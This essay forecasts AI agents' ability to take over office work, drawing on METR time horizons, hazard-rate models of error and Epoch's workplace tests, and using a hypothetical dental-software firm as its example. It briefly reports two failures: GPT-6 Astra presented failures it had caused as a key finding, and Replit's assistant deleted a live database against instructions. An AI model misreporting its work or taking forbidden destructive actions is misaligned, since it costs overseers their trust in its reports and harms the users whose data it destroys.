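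METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. An error that makes every task look twice as long as it is doubles every horizon but does not change the doubling time. The growth estimate could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. In that case, METR has understated the length of those tasks, and horizons have grown faster than its chart shows.

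Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so a small improvement was enough to move a model's horizon across that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easy range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may have inflated the measured growth rate since 2023. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential, and outside the easy range they found that difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Their data can't show whether this continues for tasks that take weeks or months.

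### Tasks that need judgement

Some of the new tasks in the November update have no answer that a program can check. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Faisal agrees, but also quotes METR's rating of Claude Opus 5.5 on this task as "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar". The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

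Designing an evaluation resembles a manager's work. Suppose the dental-software firm wants its calendar to handle clinics with several sites. Before anyone writes code, someone has to decide what the new calendar must do, which clinics' requests to refuse, and how to tell whether the result is good enough.

These results also can't be plotted on the chart, because a rating such as "borderline above the bar" isn't a length of time and so has no doubling time. METR has too few such tasks to predict how quickly AI will improve at them. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The evidence is thin, but it is consistent with the *AI 2027* forecasters' decision to make a separate allowance, beyond task length, for work without ready-made feedback.

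### What a work-week horizon means to a firm

METR says on its results page that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its chart has nonetheless become a popular argument that AI will soon replace office workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* finds that posts sharing the chart imply this, and often state it outright.

Part of the reason is that METR timed people who were new to the task, like a recent hire or a freelance contractor, whereas a firm's own staff already know the software and its history. Suppose a contractor needs eight hours to find the double-booking fault and the engineer who wrote the calendar needs two. METR would count this as an eight-hour task, but the firm saves only two hours of its engineer's time by giving it to AI. For jobs like this, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to about ten hours of an experienced employee's work. This fourfold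 difference should shrink for longer jobs, because a contractor who spends six months on the calendar eventually knows it as well as anyone.

The tasks are also less messy than most paid work. Each has a clear goal and an automatic score, and none requires asking a client to clarify the request. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. They also did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole rather than with an automatic test, which can pass code that a colleague would refuse to merge.

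Software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks make up nearly all of METR's suite. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends that started from different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some field were 100 times shorter than the current 40 hours in software, it would be 24 minutes. The dental-software firm can't assume that an agent able to do a week of programming can also do a week of bookkeeping.

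A horizon doesn't measure how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a job that would take a person a week might be finished within a day or two.

### Long jobs and short ones

METR counts a task as long only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system may be a long task, because each fix exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

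A firm can define its threshold for handing over a whole function as the length of the longest task in that function that it can't split. Agents need a horizon at least that long at the success rate the firm requires. The total amount of work in the function doesn't affect the threshold. The task lengths below are invented, but a firm could estimate its own from timesheets.

| Function | A typical task | The longest task that resists splitting |
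| --- | --- | --- |
| Support | Answering a ticket, 15 minutes | Tracing a fault that affects a single practice, 8 hours |
| Accounts and administration | Entering an invoice, 5 minutes | Preparing the annual accounts, 30 hours |
| Sales | Replying to an enquiry, 20 minutes | Winning a chain of 30 practices, 40 hours over six months |
| Engineering | Fixing a fault, 4 hours | Rebuilding the calendar for clinics with several sites, 500 hours |
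| Management | Approving a refund, 5 minutes | Launching a second product, 2,000 hours |

Support consists almost entirely of short tasks. If support is as easy for AI as software work, a 15-minute ticket was within the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon had passed eight hours by early 2026. If task length were the trigger, a firm could have handed over support months ago. If it hasn't, the obstacle is probably errors, cost or access to the firm's systems, and longer time horizons are unlikely to change its decision.

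Tickets aren't completely independent, though. Someone who answers 50 of them may notice that nine describe the same fault, which 50 separate people would miss. Agents that split the queue and share no notes would miss it too. The firm could address this by having one agent read all the tickets each evening, which is again a short task.

Sales tasks take much longer on the calendar than in hours of work. Winning the chain of practices takes 40 hours of work spread over six months, and a time horizon counts only the 40 hours. Much of the difficulty is remembering in June what someone promised in January, and judging when to call again. A self-contained software task tests neither, so the 40 hours in the table probably understate how hard this job is for AI.

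Length matters most in engineering and management. The engineers could divide up the calendar rebuild, but they would have to keep coordinating, because a decision in the first week about how to store appointments limits what everyone can do in the tenth. An agent with a 40-hour horizon could do large parts of the project, but an engineer would still have to make the parts work together. Reaching a 500-hour horizon would take 3.6 doublings, or 13 months at the pace in the November update. Engineering would then pass the length test at 50% success, but management still would not.

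The firm can lower these figures by reorganising its work. If the engineers write down their early design decisions and settle how the parts of the calendar connect, several people can build the parts separately, and the longest piece might shrink from 500 hours to 100. The firm would then reach the length threshold about eight months (2.3 doublings) sooner, with no extra improvement in AI. Launching a second product is harder to divide, because what the firm should build in the autumn depends on how dentists responded to the version they saw in the spring.

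### From a work week to a work year

The launch in the last row of the table takes 2,000 hours, about one person's work year. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, the number of doublings needed is:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 40) = log₂(50) ≈ 5.6

If AI's task horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one year about 20 months after November 2026, in summer 2028. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take about 40 months, until spring 2030.

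Those dates are for 50% success, and a firm would not keep using an AI that failed at half of its year-long tasks. They also depend on the assumptions that the 40-hour starting level is exact and that every field is like software. Correcting for each of these adds a fixed number of doublings, so the delay in months depends on how fast task length doubles.

| Change to the calculation | Doublings | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
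| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting level wrong by a factor of 2.3 | 1.2 more or fewer | 4 more or fewer | 8 more or fewer |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 2.3 more | 8 more | 16 more |
| A field where AI's horizon is 10 times shorter | 3.3 more | 12 more | 23 more |
| A field where AI's horizon is 100 times shorter | 6.6 more | 24 more | 47 more |

Kokotajlo required a one-year horizon at 80% success for replacing an AI company's programmers. With that correction alone, the dates become spring 2029 and summer 2031. The uncertainty about the starting level, which made METR's intervals so wide, matters least.

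The doubling time may not stay constant. *metr time horizons now 10x year* attributes the recent pace to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could increase it quickly when it used little of their computing power, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power. The post therefore forecast that growth in task length would slow in 2026 or 2027. The November doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so no slowdown had appeared by then. If that pace held for another year and then returned to seven months per doubling, AI would reach 2,000-hour tasks after about 28 months instead of 20.

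AI's contribution to its own development could instead shorten the timeline. Lifland and colleagues rely on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before. If doublings came twice as quickly as in the November update, the calculation would give ten months. That probably overstates the effect, because the 3.6-month figure comes from recent models and may already include some of the acceleration.

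Even so, the choice of field adds more uncertainty to the calculation than the pace does. A range of 10 to 40 months covers both of these arguments, but moving to a field where AI's horizon is 100 times shorter can add almost four years. Software horizons aren't a reliable guide even to other work at AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

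The assumption most likely to fail is that a year-long job differs from a week-long job only in length. Launching a second product means persuading dentists to try it, dropping features nobody uses and deciding whether to carry on after a bad quarter. METR's ratings for judgement tasks are the nearest evidence on this kind of work, but they don't include the starting horizon in hours that the formula needs to produce a date for the launch.

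## Error rates on work with many steps

METR reports the task lengths at which agents succeed 50% and 80% of the time, but few firms would let an agent run their payroll if it got one run in five wrong. The task length at which an agent would succeed 99% of the time depends on how its errors build up over a long job, which is unclear from METR's data.

### Chains and checks

If a job has *n* steps, all of which must be right, and each is right with probability *p* regardless of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A 100-step job therefore succeeds 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 90% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable. The error rate a firm can allow per step is roughly the rate it can allow for the whole job divided by the number of steps. To get a 100-step job right 99% of the time, an agent can make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

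If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps, and the errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task without one. A firm can raise that to about 90% without a better agent by having someone check each step before the next one starts. If the checker catches and corrects nine errors in ten, the effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%.

The check has to be accurate, though. One that catches only half the errors raises the success rate to 61%. If a check also rejects 1% of correct steps, it produces about one false alarm per job, slightly more than the 0.9 real errors it catches. A person who finds that about half the alarms are false may start to ignore them. Checking every step is also slow, and a firm with better agents could check only the end of the chain.

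Agents could do some of this checking themselves, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something the agents had already seen or written contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. In one released log from a simulated software company, an agent was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

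Those systems are older than today's best agents, and an AI model did the tracing. Still, the result suggests that a checker who reads what the agents ignored could catch many errors. Going back to an earlier saved state helps less often. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, and that in most of the others the agent would have repeated the same bad plan.

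### A constant hazard rate

Real work doesn't come in equal steps that anyone can count. The philosopher Toby Ord avoids this problem by measuring the chain in human working time. The model in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) has a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent which hasn't failed yet is equally likely to fail in any minute of the task. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then:

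S(t) = 2^(−t ÷ T)

*T* is the half-life, the task length at which success falls to 50%, which is also METR's 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The half-life also determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

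Ord also explains this as a chain: a longer task contains more subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task. An hour's work has the same success rate whether we count it as one task or as six ten-minute tasks, because the rate depends on the total time. If this is right, agents seldom recover from their mistakes.

The model fits METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve does, better for some agents and worse for others, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, and METR measured about 0.25. It also explains why METR found nearly identical doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons, 212 and 213 days. If each generation of AI lowers the hazard rate by the same factor throughout the task, all the horizons grow at the same pace. Ord presented this as a rough regularity in one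 set of tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the same exponential decay model to mathematical programming puzzles and found that it ranked the AI models much as a METR-style curve did.

An agent's half-life in one kind of work may be a poor guide to its half-life in another. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks, split equally among software, web research and document processing. With partial credit for finished subtasks, the average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 for jobs of up to five minutes to 0.44 for jobs of two hours or more. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. For the dental-software firm, dividing a long document job into short ones would therefore gain almost nothing, because the agents scored little better on the short ones.

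### A falling hazard, or a mixture of tasks

Ord noticed that human results didn't fit a constant hazard rate. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the curve may combine results from stronger and weaker testers.

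In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of survival times. Written with the same half-life, it is:

S(t) = 2^(−(t ÷ T)^k)

The hazard rate stays constant over a task if the shape *k* is 1, rises if *k* is above 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted Hamilton's result in February, mainly because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. It was around 0.6 for most models and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had longer half-lives but much the same *k*. A lower *k* means more success on tasks far beyond the half-life and less on very short ones, so the correction improves the outlook for users who can tolerate frequent failures and worsens it for those who need high reliability.

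The title of Ord's post is stronger than the data justify. METR's curve compares separate tasks of different lengths, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard rate appear to fall with length even if it never falls within any task. Suppose half of a firm's tasks are easy, with a half-life of 160 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 10 hours. An agent completes 73% of 10-hour tasks. If the hazard rate were the same for every task, it would complete 53% of 20-hour tasks and 28% of 40-hour tasks. With the mixture, it completes 58% and 45%, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks are on easy tasks.

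Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of the kind Hamilton fitted is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard rate within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative, because they usually end the same way if the task's difficulty decides the outcome, whereas random slips along the way make the outcomes differ. Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard rate, but some evidence of a rising one for several of the strongest models.

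Calculating the success rate of a long task from a fixed error rate per step assumes that the opening steps are as hard as they would be on their own. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic in which a 24-step task was exactly the first half of a 48-step task. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. A second model showed a larger drop on longer chains. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, although for Qwen3-8B these added only 144 tokens (roughly, word fragments). These are small models doing sums, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an agent doing bookkeeping. But the result is still a problem for the calculation, because a longer task can make each step harder.

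In Zhao's experiment, Qwen3-8B's error rate returned to the level of a short task when it received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct result of step 24 supplied. This suggests that a firm could reduce errors in a long job by having someone confirm the figures halfway through and then starting a new agent from those figures.

### The 99% horizon

A firm giving an agent a new task can use any of these curves to describe how success falls with length, whatever happens inside the task. But curves that agree across the range of METR's data disagree in the range firms need to know about. The table assumes a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about the level Faisal reports for the best models in November 2026. For METR's type of curve, it also assumes an 80% horizon a fifth as long.

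| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | METR's type of curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 3 seconds | 47 seconds |

The constant-hazard horizon is about twice as long as the Weibull one at 80% success and 17 times as long at 99%. The Weibull's shape parameter also matters, and Hamilton's estimates of it for the best models went up to 0.9, which would give a 99% horizon of 22 minutes. The data aren't enough to tell which curve is right. METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data. In the fitted versions Ord compared, the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as that of METR's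 type of curve. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

This uncertainty shifts the projected dates by more than a year. To complete eight-hour tasks 99% of the time, an agent needs a 50% horizon of about 550 hours under a constant hazard rate, or about 9,300 hours under the Weibull model. If the 50% horizon of software agents doubles every 3.6 months from 40 hours, they would reach the first threshold in early 2028 and the second in spring 2029.

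More data could settle it, but METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of time horizons, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. Its whole January suite had 228. The share of broken or unfair tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because if it were 2%, even a perfect agent would score 98% and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR's published 80% horizon is not independent evidence about higher success rates either. METR fits two parameters to all the tasks together, so an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

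Such choices also affect the middle of the curve. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI in the range of 2 to 30 minutes. The 99% horizons in the table fall almost exactly in that range, so a small error in the success rate would shift those horizons a lot. For short tasks, a firm would therefore learn more from the error rate on its own work than from any horizon.

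### What an average success rate leaves out

Two agents that both get 99% of support tickets right can be very different to work with. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation. Consistency is whether repeated attempts give the same result, and robustness is whether the agent copes when a tool fails or someone rewords the request. Predictability is whether the agent's confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong, and safety is how much damage its failures do.

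One study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. Accuracy rose substantially, while a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose only a little. The customer-service test had just 26 usable tasks, and the combined score's equal weighting is a subjective choice, so the separate results are more useful. Models became better at stating their overall chance of being right. Consistency stayed low, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can attempt a task in more ways.

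A firm benefits from an agent's consistency only if it can tell which tasks the agent handles consistently. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier customer-service test in which GPT-4o completed 61% of tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would be about 2%. Like GPT-5 on METR's tasks, GPT-4o was dependable on some tasks and not on others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends comparing the observed and predicted figures before treating repeated runs as independent. A firm that knew which tickets the agent handled dependably could give it those and keep the rest.

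Repeating a task and comparing the answers won't expose every error. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning on patient records, separately counts cases where a system gives the same wrong answer on every attempt. A majority vote among the attempts would select the wrong answer in those cases.

A firm can check less of an agent's work if the agent's errors are predictable. Suppose the dental-software firm's support agent is right on 90% of tickets and reports 90% confidence on every one. Its confidence is accurate on average but useless for deciding which tickets a person should read. If it instead reported low confidence on 200 of every 1,000 tickets, and those included 90 of its 100 errors, one employee could catch most of the errors by reading a fifth of the tickets. Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones had generally improved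 in customer service but not on the general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models were worse.

An average error rate also doesn't show how bad the worst failure is. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues found that severe violations were rare, and that the most common kind in customer service was a wrong charge or refund. They therefore keep safety out of their combined score, and mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. If the dental firm's agent makes ten mistakes in 1,000 tickets and each costs $20, the total is $200. If one of the ten deletes a practice's appointment history, the error rate is still 1%, but the firm may lose the client.

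Copies of an agent can also fail together. Suppose the firm has 1,000 client practices and each has a 1% chance of a calendar error in any month. If the errors are independent, about ten practices call in a normal month, which four support staff can manage. If every copy misreads the same daylight-saving rule, the firm gets no calls for years and then 1,000 in one morning. The average number of errors is the same in both cases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which institutions that all use one model make perfectly correlated errors.

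*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' answers match each other more than they match the correct answer, especially if the models are large or come from the same company. Buying a second model to check the first therefore helps less, because it may miss the same errors that the first one makes. This weakens the check that was supposed to catch nine errors in ten. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that using one algorithm everywhere is less of a problem than its critics suppose. But their paper is mainly about fairness, such as whether every employer rejects the same person, rather than errors across a support desk's 1,000 calls. The firm can, however, fix a shared flaw in every copy with one correction.

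### How reliable a firm needs AI to be

The required level of reliability varies. The METR note puts it at 98% or more for some tasks where errors matter and are hard to spot. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. An assistant can be less reliable because a person reads its work before anyone acts on it.

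A firm can estimate its own level from the cost of an error, the chance of catching it and the human error rate in the same job. It loses nothing by handing over a task as long as the extra errors cost less than the money saved:

highest acceptable AI error rate = human error rate + saving per task ÷ (chance an error escapes × cost of an escaped error)

The saving is what the firm gains per task before subtracting the cost of uncaught errors. The formula assumes that human and AI errors are equally easy to catch and equally costly. The figures below are invented, but the contrast between adverts and payroll would hold even if they changed a lot.

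| Task | Human error rate | Saving per task | Chance an error escapes | Cost of an escaped error | Highest acceptable AI error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting an advert | 10% | $2 | 5% | $50 | 90% |
| Fixing a calendar fault | 5% | $100 | 20% | $2,000 | 30% |
| Answering a support ticket | 3% | $2 | 40% | $50 | 13% |
| Preparing a payslip | 0.2% | $2 | 50% | $500 | 1% |

A bad advert is obvious to the salesperson who reads it, and one that slips through wastes little money. On these figures, the firm could tolerate the errors that escape even if nine drafts in ten were bad, though the cost of retries would make it stop using the agent long before that. Payslip errors are harder to spot because a wrong payslip looks just like a right one. An underpaid employee will probably complain, but an overpaid one may not, and by the time anyone notices, the firm may also have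 sent the wrong amount to the tax office. The agent saves the same $2 per payslip but has to be right 99% of the time. A misread tax table would also affect all 20 payslips at once, which the formula doesn't capture.

The level can vary as much within a function as between functions. An advert that falsely promises compliance with a medical privacy law could cost far more than $50, so the firm might let AI write adverts freely but have a person approve any legal claim. The formula fits management worst, because nobody can tell for months whether raising prices was a mistake, and even then the founder's own error rate at such decisions is unknown.

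Human error rates are hard to estimate even for tasks with clear answers. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI with METR's human testers instead of with a fixed percentage, and defines the horizon as the longest task on which AI is more reliable than the testers. Measured this way, horizons doubled every 1.9 months. But a follow-up, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, shows that the estimated length of the horizon is very sensitive to the human baseline. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 drops from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes. A firm that has never measured its bookkeeper's errors would have similar trouble judging whether AI is more reliable.

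Payroll also shows why the choice of curve matters. If a payslip takes the bookkeeper five minutes and payroll is as easy for AI as software is, an agent with a 40-hour half-life would get 0.14% of payslips wrong under a constant hazard rate, 0.5% under METR's type of curve and 1.7% under the Weibull. Only the Weibull rate fails the 1% requirement. At 240 payslips a year, the agent would make about one error every three years, one a year or four a year, respectively.

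The firm could estimate the agent's error rate by having it redo old payslips for which the firm knows the correct amounts. If the agent gets 300 in a row right, the firm can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the agent matches the bookkeeper's 0.2%, the firm would need about 1,500 correct payslips in a row, which is more than six years' worth. The test would also have to include awkward cases, such as parental leave and someone who left in the middle of the month, because the firm would learn little from 300 copies of an ordinary month about the payslips most likely to go wrong.

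## The bar of work accepted without correction

Most of the dental-software firm's work is harder to score than a payslip, which is either right or wrong. A sales proposal to a chain of 30 practices might have the right price but leave out how the chain would move its old appointments to the new system. To decide whether an agent can write such proposals, the firm needs an acceptance bar, the quality a piece of work must reach for the firm to use it without a human correcting it.

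### Why partial credit misleads

Tests of AI on realistic work often report the share of requirements that an agent met, which makes the agent look closer to the bar than it is. Suppose the proposal has 20 requirements and takes a salesperson eight hours to write, or 24 minutes per requirement. An agent's draft meets 13 of the requirements. The salesperson doesn't know which seven are faulty, so they check all 20, at ten minutes each, and then redo the seven. This takes a little over six hours, so the salesperson saves 23% of the time even though the agent met 65% of the requirements.

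Even a perfect draft would save only 58%, because the salesperson would still spend 200 minutes checking it. The firm saves the rest when drafts are right so consistently that nobody needs to check them. In this example, dropping the check saves more time (200 minutes) than improving the draft from 13 requirements to 20 (168 minutes).

An average score also doesn't show how many pieces of work are usable. An agent that averages 65% on 100 proposals might write 65 perfect ones and 35 worthless ones, in which case the firm could send the 65 once someone had identified them. Or each proposal might lack about a third of what the client asked for, in which case the firm could send none.

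One solution is to count only work that meets nearly every requirement. *DAYJOB*, a benchmark from Surge AI, which supplies AI developers with training data, does this for tax work. It gives agents 50 professional assignments with 1,789 files in total, and an attempt passes if it scores 95% on the rubric, the list of requirements graders use. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts. The assignments include estates and international taxation, which are probably harder than anything the dental firm's two accounts staff do, so agents might pass more often on the firm's own work.

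### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

*How close is AI to taking my job* describes Epoch AI's first attempt to test agents on the work of its own staff. The researcher Anson Ho gave some regular work tasks to the best agents available in February 2026. The agents failed all of them, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a larger test in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists these areas as graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

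Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could automate the task. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

They also warn that AI may not be 65% of the way to automating the tasks, because the items it meets may be the easy ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone marking the write-up item by item could give it a respectable score even though its main conclusion was worthless.

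Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple chart. In general, the leading models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks with no clear specification, such as designing an informative experiment. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

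The comparison is slightly unfair to AI. A new employee's first chart might also be crowded, but a colleague would point this out and the employee would redo it.

On 17 November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

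AI cleared this bar on one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable one at the first attempt most of the time, so Hong and colleagues removed chart-making from the test, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This handover is small, but it followed directly from a measured result. It also needed much less reliability than payroll would, because anyone can see when a chart is bad and it is easy to make another.

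Removing the tasks that AI can do leaves the ones it still fails, so Epoch's average score could stay at 65% for years while its staff hand over one task after another. The number of tasks handed over would be a better measure of how far automation had progressed.

### Delegated tasks at OpenAI and Google

Epoch chose its tasks for a test, whereas OpenAI has data on the tasks its researchers actually give to agents. OpenAI published its latest figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents now complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's figure for March was 23%. The measure is close to an acceptance rate because it counts tasks that agents finish without human help.

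The 46% average covers very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of ... research tasks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A manager at OpenAI could reasonably hand over most of the checks and very little of the inference coding, so the average would be a poor guide to either.

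Agents may still need human help to complete longer tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an earlier OpenAI report on data from January to July. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A firm that counted all of these tasks as successes would overestimate how much of its work it could leave to agents.

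Google has started to publish similar data in the model card (the developer's description of a new model) for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam uses both companies' figures to estimate time horizons for real work. At 80% success, Naam's ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

### Naam's case against the forecasts

Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's tests badly overstate what AI can do at work, which is messier than the tests. Naam estimates that the best models on 1 September would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam uses the same models on both sides of the comparison. The original *AI 2027* scenario is further off, by factors of 111 and 114.

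Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. Naam doesn't blame the forecasters, who didn't have this data when they built their models, but thinks they should now change their minds.

One objection to Naam's comparison is that the 26.7 hours isn't a METR measurement. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's units, and the conversion may be inaccurate. METR's November results suggest a lower figure, since a 50% horizon of 40 hours would put the 80% horizon at about 8 hours. That is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, not 133 times, but it is close to Naam's figure for matched models, so most of the argument still holds.

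A stronger objection is that some of the tasks were impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find the bug behind a strange result when there is no bug. Impossible tasks cap the success rate, as broken ones do in METR's tests, and a share just under 20% could explain Naam's whole result. If 19% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete nearly 99% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the type of curve METR uses, this makes the agent's measured 80% horizon 33 times shorter than it would be if every task were possible.

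However, impossible tasks are a much weaker explanation for the 46% success rate. On METR's type of curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks. Impossible tasks alone could reduce this to 46% only if they made up about half of what OpenAI's researchers delegate, which is hard to believe of people who know their field. The 46% is therefore better evidence for Naam's view than the 80% horizons in Naam's own charts.

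Some of the difference probably comes from how people estimate task length. METR times newcomers, who might need 12 hours for work that takes an OpenAI researcher three. If the three-hour figure is a researcher's working time, the expected success rate falls from 90% to 74%. Impossible tasks, unclear instructions and poor judgement would then have to explain the remaining 28 percentage points.

Researchers also choose what to delegate, which could bias the figures in either direction. If they delegate only the jobs that suit agents, 46% overstates how reliable the agents are. But people tend to try harder jobs on a better agent, which would keep the success rate down even as the agents improved. This could explain part of the slow growth that Naam found. OpenAI could check this by giving its newest agents the same tasks that its researchers delegated in March.

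Naam's critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, and complains that it hasn't released anything as detailed as OpenAI has. In Epoch's test, Fable 5.1 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on the same office tasks. Those results give no sign that Anthropic's public models are far ahead at this kind of work, though the company may have stronger ones in-house.

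### Simulated workdays

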